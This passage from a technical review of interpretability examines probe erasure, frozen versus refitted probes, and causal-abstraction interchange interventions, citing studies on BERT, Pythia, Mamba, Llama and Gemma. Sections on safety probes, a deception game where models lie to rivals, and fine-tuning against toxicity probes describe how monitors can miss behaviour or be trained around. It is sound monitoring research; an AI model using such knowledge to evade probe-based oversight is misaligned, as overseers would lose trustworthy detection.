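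Jiang repeated the test on two larger pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Pythia-160M, a transformer, has 12 layers, and Mamba-130M has 24. Both use vectors of 768 numbers. The limit was now 256 directions.

| Task and model | New probe's accuracy | Relative loss | Relative loss, random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
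| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Only 4 of these 16 runs reached chance, which is 0.09 for Dyck-2. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. That is plausible for Parity, where random deletion did almost no harm. But for Pythia on Dyck-2, random deletion alone caused a loss of 0.42, so some of the loss is probably unrelated to bracket depth.

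### When the architecture almost guarantees failure

Most of the Parity and S3 results come from layer 3, the last of the four. Jiang notes that in Mamba-130M, the final block's output goes only to a normalisation step and the output head. If the small networks end the same way, as is usual, then only a normalisation step and a linear classifier follow layer 3, and the classifier predicts the same label that the erasure targets.

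A large loss is then almost certain in advance. If the unchanged output head received h' directly after complete linear erasure, it could not achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. It could do better only if the normalisation, which rescales each vector according to its size, made a nonlinear trace usable, or if its accuracy were above chance despite its poor loss. This is an inference from the architecture, not a result Jiang reports. If it is right, Mamba-2's losses of 97% and 98% mostly confirm that the erasure worked, because a network cannot output an answer that is missing from its last layer, however it computed that answer.

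One of Jiang's runs seems to contradict this. In one seed of Mamba on Parity, erasure finished after 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, and the model lost no accuracy. Jiang describes the property as linearly undecodable at that layer, though the model still solves the task. But if only a normalisation and a linear head follow, h' must still contain information about parity that the head can use. Either the normalisation turned differences in vector size into a usable signal, or a linear signal was present and the probe missed it. Jiang does not treat this result as specific to Mamba, because results for other models also varied widely between seeds.

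Results from earlier layers are more informative, because the layers that follow could use nonlinear traces or rebuild what is missing. The transformer's loss of 0.83 on Dyck-2 came from deleting 32 directions at layer 0, and the three remaining layers evidently could not make up for the deletion. But a new probe still reached 31% accuracy after 100 deletions, more than three times chance, so this result also shows that the model depends on certain directions, not that it needs the property itself.

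### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Researchers often pick the layer where a probe is most accurate and ablate there. Jiang tested this choice by deleting a single probe direction at every layer of the pretrained models. The table gives the results for Dyck-2, including those for a larger, 24-layer Pythia model. All figures except the layer numbers are percentages, and the losses are relative.

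| Model | Most readable layer | Probe accuracy there | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

On Dyck-2, deletion did the most harm in all three models several layers before the probe reached its highest accuracy. In Mamba, the loss fell from 46.3% to 0.7% over the last four layers, while the probe's accuracy rose to its maximum. The exact layers are uncertain because the standard deviations of the largest losses were between 19 and 23 points. The mismatch appeared only on Dyck-2. On Parity and S3, deletion did the most harm to Pythia-160M at the layer where the probe was most accurate, with losses of only 3.6% and 1.7%. Mamba-130M had no layer on these tasks where deleting the probe direction clearly did more harm than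 deleting a random direction.

A loss near zero can mean that the deletion hardly changed anything. In Mamba-130M's last layer, the Parity probe's direction accounted for no more of the variation in h than a random direction, so the lack of effect there is uninformative. In another test, Jiang copied the whole vector at one position of layer 22 from a run on one input into a run on another. This moved the score for the first input's answer 97.5% of the way to its original value on Parity, and 98.4% on Dyck-2. The vector therefore almost determined the output, even though deleting the probe's direction in these last layers had caused almost no loss.

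Ties in probe accuracy can also make a layer look more or less fragile than it is. In the four-layer networks, probes for Dyck-2 reached 100% accuracy at several consecutive layers, so the best layer was picked by chance. For Mamba, this was layer 2 in two seeds and layer 3 in the other two. Deletion caused a drop of 12% to 14% at layer 2 and none at layer 3, so averaging over seeds would have made a difference between layers look like variation between models. Jiang now uses the first layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the maximum.

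The probe and the deletion may also act on different vectors. For Pythia's last layer, a widely used library returns the activations after the final normalisation, while the ablation changes them before it. Jiang attributes an earlier finding, that pretrained Mamba has no fragile layer, to such a mismatch.

### What follows from a recovered probe

If a new probe recovers the property after the deletion, the property was still available to the model. The model's failure therefore doesn't show that it needs the property, nor does its continued success show that it doesn't use it.

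But if deleting a direction lowers the model's performance much more than deleting comparable random directions does, the model's output depends on that direction, even if a new probe succeeds afterward. In a separate test, Jiang trained transformers and Mamba models to predict either bracket depth or the type of bracket on top of the stack. At the most fragile layer of each network, deleting the probe's direction removed between 40% and 95% of above-chance accuracy on average, depending on the model and target. Deleting random directions never removed more than 0.08%.

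*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used the same logic on a behaviour it calls derailing. The experiment removed one direction at all 80 layers of a language model, because later layers can otherwise add it back. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the text of most answers but preserved the behaviour. The paper presents this as a test of whether the direction is necessary. The results are good evidence that the direction contributes to derailing, but 14 answers still derailed, so the model could sometimes derail without it.

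A model can also depend on a direction without depending on the property the probe was meant to find. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. On activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative reviews, even among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. Deleting one of these directions would therefore remove information about both the service and the food, and losing either could cause a drop in the model's performance.

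A recovered score doesn't prove that the deletion removed no information. Jiang's tolerance of 0.02 would count a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 as a recovery, although the probe would then make three times as many errors. Even an identical score can hide a loss. Suppose h = (x, y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the property is

f = x² + y².

A readout here can apply any function to the component of h along one direction. If it uses x, its best prediction is x² + 1, since y² averages 1, and its mean squared error is 2. After x is deleted, a refitted readout can use y and predict y² + 1, again with an error of 2, so the score doesn't change. But h determined f exactly before the deletion, and afterwards it leaves half of the variance of f unexplained. If a model computes x² + y² from both coordinates, deleting x raises its error from 0 to 3.

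The two scores agree here because x and y contribute equally to f, not because either is a copy of the other. To conclude that nothing was lost, the researcher would need a readout that could use all the information in h.

### Deletion as a check on safety probes

Some developers use linear probes to monitor language models for behaviours such as refusing requests or flattering the user. They usually validate a probe by checking that it detects the behaviour and that adding or subtracting its direction makes the behaviour more or less common. A proposal from the AI safety community adds a third check, projecting the direction out to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. This is meant to test whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour, on the grounds that if nothing changes, the model wasn't using the direction.

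Unlike the other two checks, deletion can catch a direction that steers the model but that the model doesn't normally use. Adding a large multiple of such a direction can still push activations far enough to change the behaviour. In the experiments behind the proposal, every direction could steer the model, but deleting the direction often failed to reduce the behaviour.

If deleting a direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, the interpretation depends on how the developer chose the direction. In Llama 3, deleting the difference between the class means reduced flattery, but deleting a logistic-regression probe's direction had no clear effect. This may be because, as Jiang's results suggest, deleting a logistic probe's direction usually leaves the property decodable, and the model can go on using what remains. The lack of a clear effect therefore doesn't show that Llama 3 makes no use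 of the information the probe detects. Refitting the probe would help to distinguish between a model that doesn't use this information and one that still uses what the deletion left.

For refusal in Gemma 2, deleting the difference between the class means increased the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. A surviving linear copy at that layer is a less likely explanation here, because the deletion makes the class means equal, at least on the data used to compute them. The proposal's explanation is that the two classes also differed in something else, such as formality or length, which dominated the deleted direction. Later layers may also have restored what was deleted.

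If deleting the direction reduces the behaviour more than deleting random directions does, the developer can conclude that the direction contributes to the behaviour on the inputs tested. The proposal doesn't require this comparison, only that the change be distinguishable from zero. Even with the comparison, the result wouldn't show that the behaviour requires the direction, so the monitor could still miss future instances.

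For monitoring, the most useful result may be that deleting the direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. Once the direction is gone, the probe gives the same reading for every input. If the model still refuses or flatters as often as before, the developer has seen the behaviour occur without the monitor detecting it.

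## Frozen and refitted probes as checks on an intervention

A change in a model's output is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows what the intervention did to h. Jiang checks this by refitting a probe after the deletion. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, instead train a probe on unaltered activations and keep it frozen. They argue that refitting tests the wrong thing when the aim is to explain an existing model.

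### Scores for completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues call their frozen probe a validation probe. It assigns a probability to each value of Z, which they interpret as how strongly h encodes that value. A complete intervention changes the probabilities for the target property as intended, and a selective one does not change the probabilities for other properties.

They measure both with the total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let P' be the probe's output on h'. If the researcher wanted to change Z to a new value,

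completeness = 1 − TV(P', target),

where the target distribution gives the new value a probability of 1. If the researcher wanted to remove Z, and Z has k possible values,

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(P', uniform),

where the uniform distribution gives every value the same probability. For example, suppose a probe is 80% sure after a removal that a noun is singular. The distance from 50–50 is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

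For any other property, let Q and Q' be the output of that property's own probe before and after the intervention. Then

selectivity = 1 − TV(Q', Q)/m,

where m is the largest distance from Q that any output could have. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test examples and combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

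The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but not complete, so it gets a low reliability score.

### Swapping and erasing number in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested several interventions on BERT's choice between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [...] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". They trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the probes that guided the interventions on another 40%. For the validation probes, they chose sentences so that the two properties were independent and a probe for one could not rely on the other.

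INLP and RLACE erase the subject's number. AlterRep, the method introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), swaps it. AlterRep first runs INLP and keeps all the directions that INLP found. It then puts a component back along each direction w, on the side that belongs to the chosen value:

h' = (h after INLP) ± α Σ |w·h| w.

The sign selects the value and α sets the strength. A swap is useful because it leads to a specific prediction about the model's output. In a sentence whose subject is "the skater the officers love", the main verb lies outside the relative clause, so it must agree with "skater". If changing how the model represents relative clauses shifts its choice of verb as grammar predicts, that is evidence that the model uses the feature as grammar requires.

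The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is another kind of swap, and it uses gradients. It moves every entry of h up or down by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction pushes an MLP probe towards the new value. The table gives scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
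| FGSM | Swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same directions, but AlterRep is far more complete. Canby and colleagues conclude that swapping a property is a more reliable way to study a model than erasing it. The more reliable interventions also tended to lower BERT's accuracy more. BERT's accuracy was 98.6% before any intervention, and after AlterRep it chose the wrong verb almost every time.

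However, the damage is not a fair comparison between swapping and erasing, because a model with the wrong grammatical number will nearly always predict the wrong verb, while a model with no number information can still be right by chance. The subject was singular in 69.8% of the test sentences, so always predicting the singular verb would give 69.8% accuracy. The selectivity scores are also narrow. They cover only one other property, so AlterRep's score would have been the same if it had also changed BERT's representation of tense.

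The ranking of methods is not settled either. These figures come from the February 2025 version, where gradient-based swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep only in layers 10 to 12. In the version published that December, Canby and colleagues report that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

### Whether the model already uses the property

Canby and colleagues say that earlier critics of these methods had only shown that someone could train a model to recover an erased property, though Kumar and colleagues, one of their examples, had also measured damage to frozen classifiers. The purpose of studying an existing model is to find out whether it already uses the property. The layers after h cannot adapt to h', so Canby and colleagues keep the probe frozen too.

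This is also why they want a probe to give each value a probability of 50% after a two-valued property is removed. A probe trained on erased vectors would learn how common each value is and would predict "singular" with a probability of about 70%. A frozen probe isn't trained on erased vectors, so it can't learn these frequencies from them.

The argument is a good reason to run the original layers on h', but it doesn't show that a frozen probe is the right check on the removal. Neither the probe nor the downstream layers adapt, but they have different weights, so the probe can fail while those layers still decode Z from directions it ignores. Researchers who refit a probe after an erasure need not assume that the model could be retrained in the same way. They are testing whether h' still contains information about Z that the existing layers might use.

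A frozen probe can also fail because the format of the activations has changed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested frozen linear probes on random networks. The probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new text with numbering, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without it. According to the paper, such a failure does not show that the representation contains no recoverable information.

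*Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to compare how language models represent a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the original model still worked on the post-trained model at the positions of the text itself. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, the paper found that post-training had reorganised the information. Probes trained and tested on the same version could still decode authorship there, but in four of six model families, their performance on at least one collection of texts was worse after post-training. A frozen probe alone could not have distinguished the reorganisation from this loss of decodability.

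### Erased vectors as unfamiliar input

Canby and colleagues themselves raise a related problem with erasure. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with the other number, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Nobody can therefore train a probe on genuine number-free activations, so the frozen probe has to extrapolate. They suggest that this explains the low scores of INLP and RLACE, and they blame the idea of a nullified representation rather than the two methods.

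The problem may lie in the score instead. For a two-valued property, INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave its predicted value an average probability of about 83%. But the formula doesn't take the correct value into account, so a probe can be 83% sure and still be right no more often than chance.

In the earlier example with two noisy copies of y, the best probe computes the log-odds of y = +1 as 8x1 + 2x2. Mean projection deletes the direction (1, 1) and leaves ((x1 − x2)/2, (x2 − x1)/2), which contains only noise. On these vectors, the frozen probe's log-odds are 3(x1 − x2), with a standard deviation of 3.35. Log-odds of 3.35 correspond to a probability of 97%, so the probe often assigns high probability to an answer that is unrelated to y.

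The table compares this complete erasure with the deletion of the probe's own direction. The last three columns are accuracies in per cent.

| Direction deleted | Completeness, frozen probe | Refitted probe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's own, (4, 1) | 1.00 | 77.2 | 22.8 | 77.2 |
| Difference between class means, (1, 1) | 0.30 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The completeness score is misleading as a measure of what h' contains. The incomplete removal gets a perfect score, and the complete one scores about as low as INLP and RLACE did on BERT. INLP's score of 0.33 could therefore mean either that it left number in place or that it removed number and produced vectors unfamiliar to the probe. The validation probes in the main results were MLPs, so they may also have detected nonlinear traces that a linear eraser leaves behind. With linear validation probes, Canby and colleagues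 found higher completeness for both INLP and RLACE, though the main trends stayed the same.

A probe's confident but random output might still matter, because the downstream layers might respond to the noise in the same way. If they do, they will act as if the subject had a definite number, and the model will not be in the neutral state that the experiment was meant to create. Whether they do depends on their own weights, so the only way to find out is to run them.

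### What each probe can establish

For an erasure, the refitted probe is the better check. If its accuracy falls to chance and the researcher has enough data, then probes of that kind can no longer predict Z from h'. Rozanova and colleagues take this result to mean only that linear probes no longer detect the feature.

A frozen probe is the better check on a swap. Suppose an intervention turns every singular vector into a plural one and every plural vector into a singular one. A probe refitted with the original labels would learn the reversed code and score as well as before, so it could not show that anything had changed. If a frozen probe's predictions are now reversed, h' contains the new value in the old format, or at least in the part of it that this probe uses.

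Neither score depends on the downstream computation, so neither can replace running the model. In the first row of the table, the frozen probe's output is exactly neutral and the refitted probe scores 77.2%, but model A does far worse than chance and model B loses only 7 points.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which a property can be decoded from the model's final scores but does not affect its answer. Let Z be 0 or 1, and let the model score its two candidate answers as 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first answer, but a classifier trained on the scores would recover Z perfectly. Decoding a property with a refitted probe, even from the final scores, therefore does not show that the model's choice depends on it.

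### Comparing one prompt with another

Researchers also use probes to compare conditions, such as different prompts or stages of training. If they refit the probe in each condition, a difference in scores can come from the activations or from the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found a large difference of this kind in a study of probes meant to detect lying.

In the experiment, the prompt gave a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asked for it. The model was supposed to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear probes to decode the secret bit from conversations with allies, then tested them on conversations with rivals. One series used Llama-3.1-8B with the same weights throughout and changed only the wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each of 14 wordings had AUROCs ranging from 0.080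 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a fifteenth wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same test trials.

For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who had only the refitted scores might conclude that certain prompts make the model hide or invert the truth. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual test on data like the training data could not have revealed the problem.

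The model's behaviour doesn't explain the spread either. Under two of the wordings the model lied to rivals about equally often, in 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Jayabahu found 12 pairs of wordings with similar rates of lying. The refitted scores within a pair differed by a median of 0.335, and the frozen scores, available for ten pairs, by a median of 0.025.

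### Labels that coincide

When the model talks to an ally, the prescribed answer is the truth. The two labels therefore agree on every training example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and a probe trained on one label is identical to a probe trained on the other. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. An AUROC of 0.080 for the truth is thus also 0.920 for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the truth can no longer be decoded.

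A small example shows how a slight change in the activations can reverse the result. Let t be the truth and a the prescribed answer, each +1 or −1, and let

h = (s₁t, s₂a),

where s₁ and s₂ depend on the prompt. On ally trials a = t, so both coordinates contain the same label, and a probe with a penalty on large weights gives them weights in proportion to s₁ and s₂. On rival trials a = −t, and the probe's output is proportional to (s₁² − s₂²)t.

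Suppose the first prompt gives s₁ = 1.2 and s₂ = 1. On rival trials, the probe outputs 0.44t and its AUROC for the truth is 1. If a second prompt gives s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.1, a probe refitted under that prompt outputs −0.21t on rival trials and its AUROC is 0. The first probe, applied unchanged under the second prompt, outputs 1.2t − 1.1t = 0.1t and still has an AUROC of 1. Truth is perfectly decodable under both prompts, and all the probes are perfect on ally trials. Jayabahu claims only that the training labels cannot determine which of the two meanings a probe's output has, not that the network contains two such separate coordinates.

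A refitted probe would normally do at least as well as a frozen one of the same kind, because training could have arrived at the frozen probe's weights. But this holds only for data like the training data, and these probes had no rival trials to learn from. When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of trial, the labels no longer coincided and the failure disappeared. A Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game lied on every rival trial. At its last layer, the probes trained only on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 over three training runs, and those trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The probes trained on both kinds also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

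Freezing a probe does not guarantee a better measurement. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, because the prompt did not state it. A frozen probe trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Even among the 14 wordings, the activations differed from those under the reference wording, and from layer 16 onwards they differed more on rival trials than on ally trials. The spread in refitted scores may therefore partly reflect real changes in h. Jayabahu recommends reporting one frozen probe's score beside the refitted scores before interpreting a difference as a change in the representation.

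After an ablation, too, a correlated feature can make Z appear to have survived. Canby and colleagues' precaution of making the two nouns' numbers independent would help here, whether the probe is frozen or refitted.

### An ablation without a causal conclusion

Jayabahu also tested whether the reward-trained Gemma model used the direction that the better probe had found. Projecting it out at layer 32 of 42 left the model's answers to allies unchanged. However, Jayabahu had decided before the run to count the ablation as successful only if a probe refitted on the altered activations scored 0.600 or below, and the refitted probe scored 1.000.

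The next method was INLP, fitted on 4,000 examples to exceed the 3,584 dimensions of h. The table gives the decodability of the bit after INLP, measured as the larger of the new probe's AUROC and 1 minus that AUROC, so that a reversed probe also counts as a success.

| Directions deleted | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

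The model still told allies the truth in at least 99.8% of trials. Two of the results at layer 32 just met the limit of 0.600, but Jayabahu also refitted probes with shuffled labels to see what chance alone would produce. The 95th percentile of those probes' results was between 0.576 and 0.581, below every value in the table. Jayabahu therefore concluded that no ablation had removed the bit and that the unchanged answers were not evidence about whether the model used it.

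This restraint is justified, though the layer-32 results narrow the possibilities. A linear signal with an AUROC of 0.6 could not by itself support answers that are right nearly every time. The model may have used a nonlinear trace, retrieved the bit again from the prompt, or already converted it into the letter it was about to output. The checking probe may also have missed some of the linear signal, because it was trained on only 420 examples.

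The more accurate probe had less effect on the model's answers when its direction was added to the activations. In a Gemma model that followed an instruction to deceive, Jayabahu added each probe's direction at layer 32 with varying strength and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The direction from the ally-only probe moved this rate between 16% and 93%. The direction from the probe trained on both kinds of trial, which was much better at decoding the truth, moved it only between 37% and 52%.

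### Retraining a probe after training against it

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal, for instance to make a model less toxic. The model may then learn to change the activations the probe depends on without changing its behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared frozen and retrained probes after such training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, and linear probes trained to detect toxic responses.

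In one method, preference training, the model produced five responses to each prompt and learned to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from a text classifier, a single probe, or the average of ten probes. In the other method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that a probe classified as toxic. Wehner and Fritz then tested held-out probes, which they had trained on the original model but not used to alter it, and new probes trained on the altered model.

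| Training | Toxic responses, % | Held-out probes, AUROC | Retrained probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, 1 probe | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, 10 probes | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe is usually enough to recover high accuracy, so developers who can retrain have little need for a large collection of held-out probes. The imitation results fit this, although the gains are small. After preference training, however, the retrained probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones in two cases and much worse in the third.

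The held-out probes are linear too, so in that third result at least one linear readout of the altered activations reached about 0.866, above the retrained probes' 0.770. The retrained probes must have missed it, perhaps because the model now produced few toxic responses to learn from. If Wehner and Fritz used 500 responses for each new probe, as they had for the original ones, only about 55 would have been toxic. A refitted probe can thus score low because it had too little data, and a frozen probe that scores higher is a simple way to notice this. All the results come from one training run per condition, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

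They also suggest that the imitation penalty lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless responses alike, which would mostly preserve their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so it would hardly change. But a monitor that kept its old threshold would miss many toxic responses, and resetting the threshold would restore much of its accuracy without training a new probe.

Training changes both h and the layers after it, so high probe scores have more than one possible explanation. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether preference training had removed the toxic processing or left it in place and still detectable while the model's responses became milder.

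## Causal abstraction: exchanging values instead of deleting them

A researcher can exchange a property's value instead of deleting the property. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of h from one run into the other, and run the later layers on the result. AlterRep also changes a value, but it builds the new value from probe directions, whereas an exchange uses one that the network computed.

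To learn anything from an exchange, the researcher needs to know what the output should be afterwards. Causal abstraction provides this prediction by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that might describe how it works.

### An algorithm as a hypothesis

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The algorithm is another, with a few variables that people can interpret. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding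 part of the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm copies p to a variable V1 and q to a variable V2, and outputs "true" if both are true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and has two neurons:

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q,
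H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.

It outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the researcher aligns V1 with H1.

An *interchange intervention* takes a base input and a source input, and replaces one value in the base run with the corresponding value from the source run. Let p be false and q true in the base, and let both be true in the source. In the algorithm, V1 becomes true and so does the output. In the network, H1 takes its source value of 0.60 and H2 keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", while the algorithm outputs "true".

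*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of n base-source pairs for which they agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ [network's output after the exchange = algorithm's output after the exchange].

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and the one above is the only failure, so IIA is 94%. Even a network left untouched would score 75%, because in 12 of the 16 pairs the exchange isn't supposed to change the output.

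A perfect score is rare in networks trained on complicated tasks. A later theory paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), therefore uses IIA to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. The paper also covers variables spread over several neurons.

### Learning what to exchange

In the example, the alignment causes the failure. The network's weights rotate the input by 20°, which spreads p over both neurons. If the researcher rotates the activations back, exchanges the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the network's output matches the algorithm's on all 16 pairs.

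Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find such rotations:

1. Multiply h by a rotation matrix R, for both the base and the source.
2. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer.

Training changes only R. The network and the algorithm stay frozen. If k is 1, the exchange takes place along a single direction v of length 1:

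h' = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

This is ablation by projection, except that the source's value replaces the one removed. The researcher has to choose k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns it. Since R is fitted, the score should come from exchanges not used to fit it, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025).

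### Exchanging one of two noisy copies

In the earlier example with two noisy copies of y, model A outputs the sign of x1 and model B the sign of x2. A refitted probe cannot distinguish these models, but exchanging values can. If the base and source have opposite values of y and the source's x1 replaces the base's, model A gives the source's answer 97.7% of the time. Model B reads x2, which still comes from the base, so it gives the source's answer only 15.9% of the time.

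The table also shows the results of exchanging x2 and of exchanging the component along the difference between the class means. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model gives the source's answer.

| Exchanged part | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 97.7 | 15.9 |
| x2 | 2.3 | 84.1 |
| Component along (1, 1) | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. After an exchange along (1, 1), the second coordinate is

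x2' = (x1 + x2)/2 from the source + (x2 − x1)/2 from the base.

The base's y cancels, and x2' now contains the source's x1 as well as its x2. Model B therefore gives the intended answer 89.7% of the time, although it is right only 84.1% of the time on ordinary inputs. The exchange has moved information from x1, which B never reads, into the coordinate B reads. A search for the direction with the highest IIA would rank (1, 1) above x2, and could lead a researcher to think B uses both copies.

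### Relations and the words that make them up

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network with three hidden layers. The network took four objects, w, x, y and z, and had to decide whether "w is the same as x" and "y is the same as z" were both true or both false. They compared several algorithms, including one that computes both equalities and then compares them, and one that only copies w and leaves the rest to the final step.

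With 16 neurons per layer, the best alignment for the two equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. The alignment for a copy of w stayed near 0.5, which is chance. A search for the identity of w within the subspace for the left-hand equality also scored about 0.5, so the subspace seemed to contain the relation between the objects but not the objects themselves.

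Geiger and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, with a different result. The task was natural language inference on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second. DAS again found a perfect alignment, in layer 9. But a search within the aligned subspace for the identity of the first word scored up to 0.98, so they concluded that BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

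An IIA of 1.00 for a property doesn't show that the network has already computed the property at the layer where the exchange happens, because the exchange can carry over the information needed to compute it, which later layers then combine. All these scores come from the data used to train the rotations, so they may be somewhat too high.

### An exchange through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe exchanges that change the output as intended by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units:

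h = (x, 0, x),
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

The output comes from h3. The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and exchange the component along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The base vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x were 5. Exchanging h1 alone does not change the output, because the output does not depend on h1. Exchanging h2 alone does not change it either, because h2 is 0 on both inputs. Exchanging both units gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The exchange along their sum changes the output because it uses the difference in h1 to give h2 a value it never has on real inputs.

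*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how alignments often set aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Problems arise when the learned direction includes some of this activity.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether this name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

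They used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in the MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name the exchange removed, and how often the model then chose the other name, as intended. A removal of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed. In the rows marked "active part only", they had removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the next step of the computation.

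| Exchanged part | Preference removed, % | Other name chosen, % |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, active part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, active part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |

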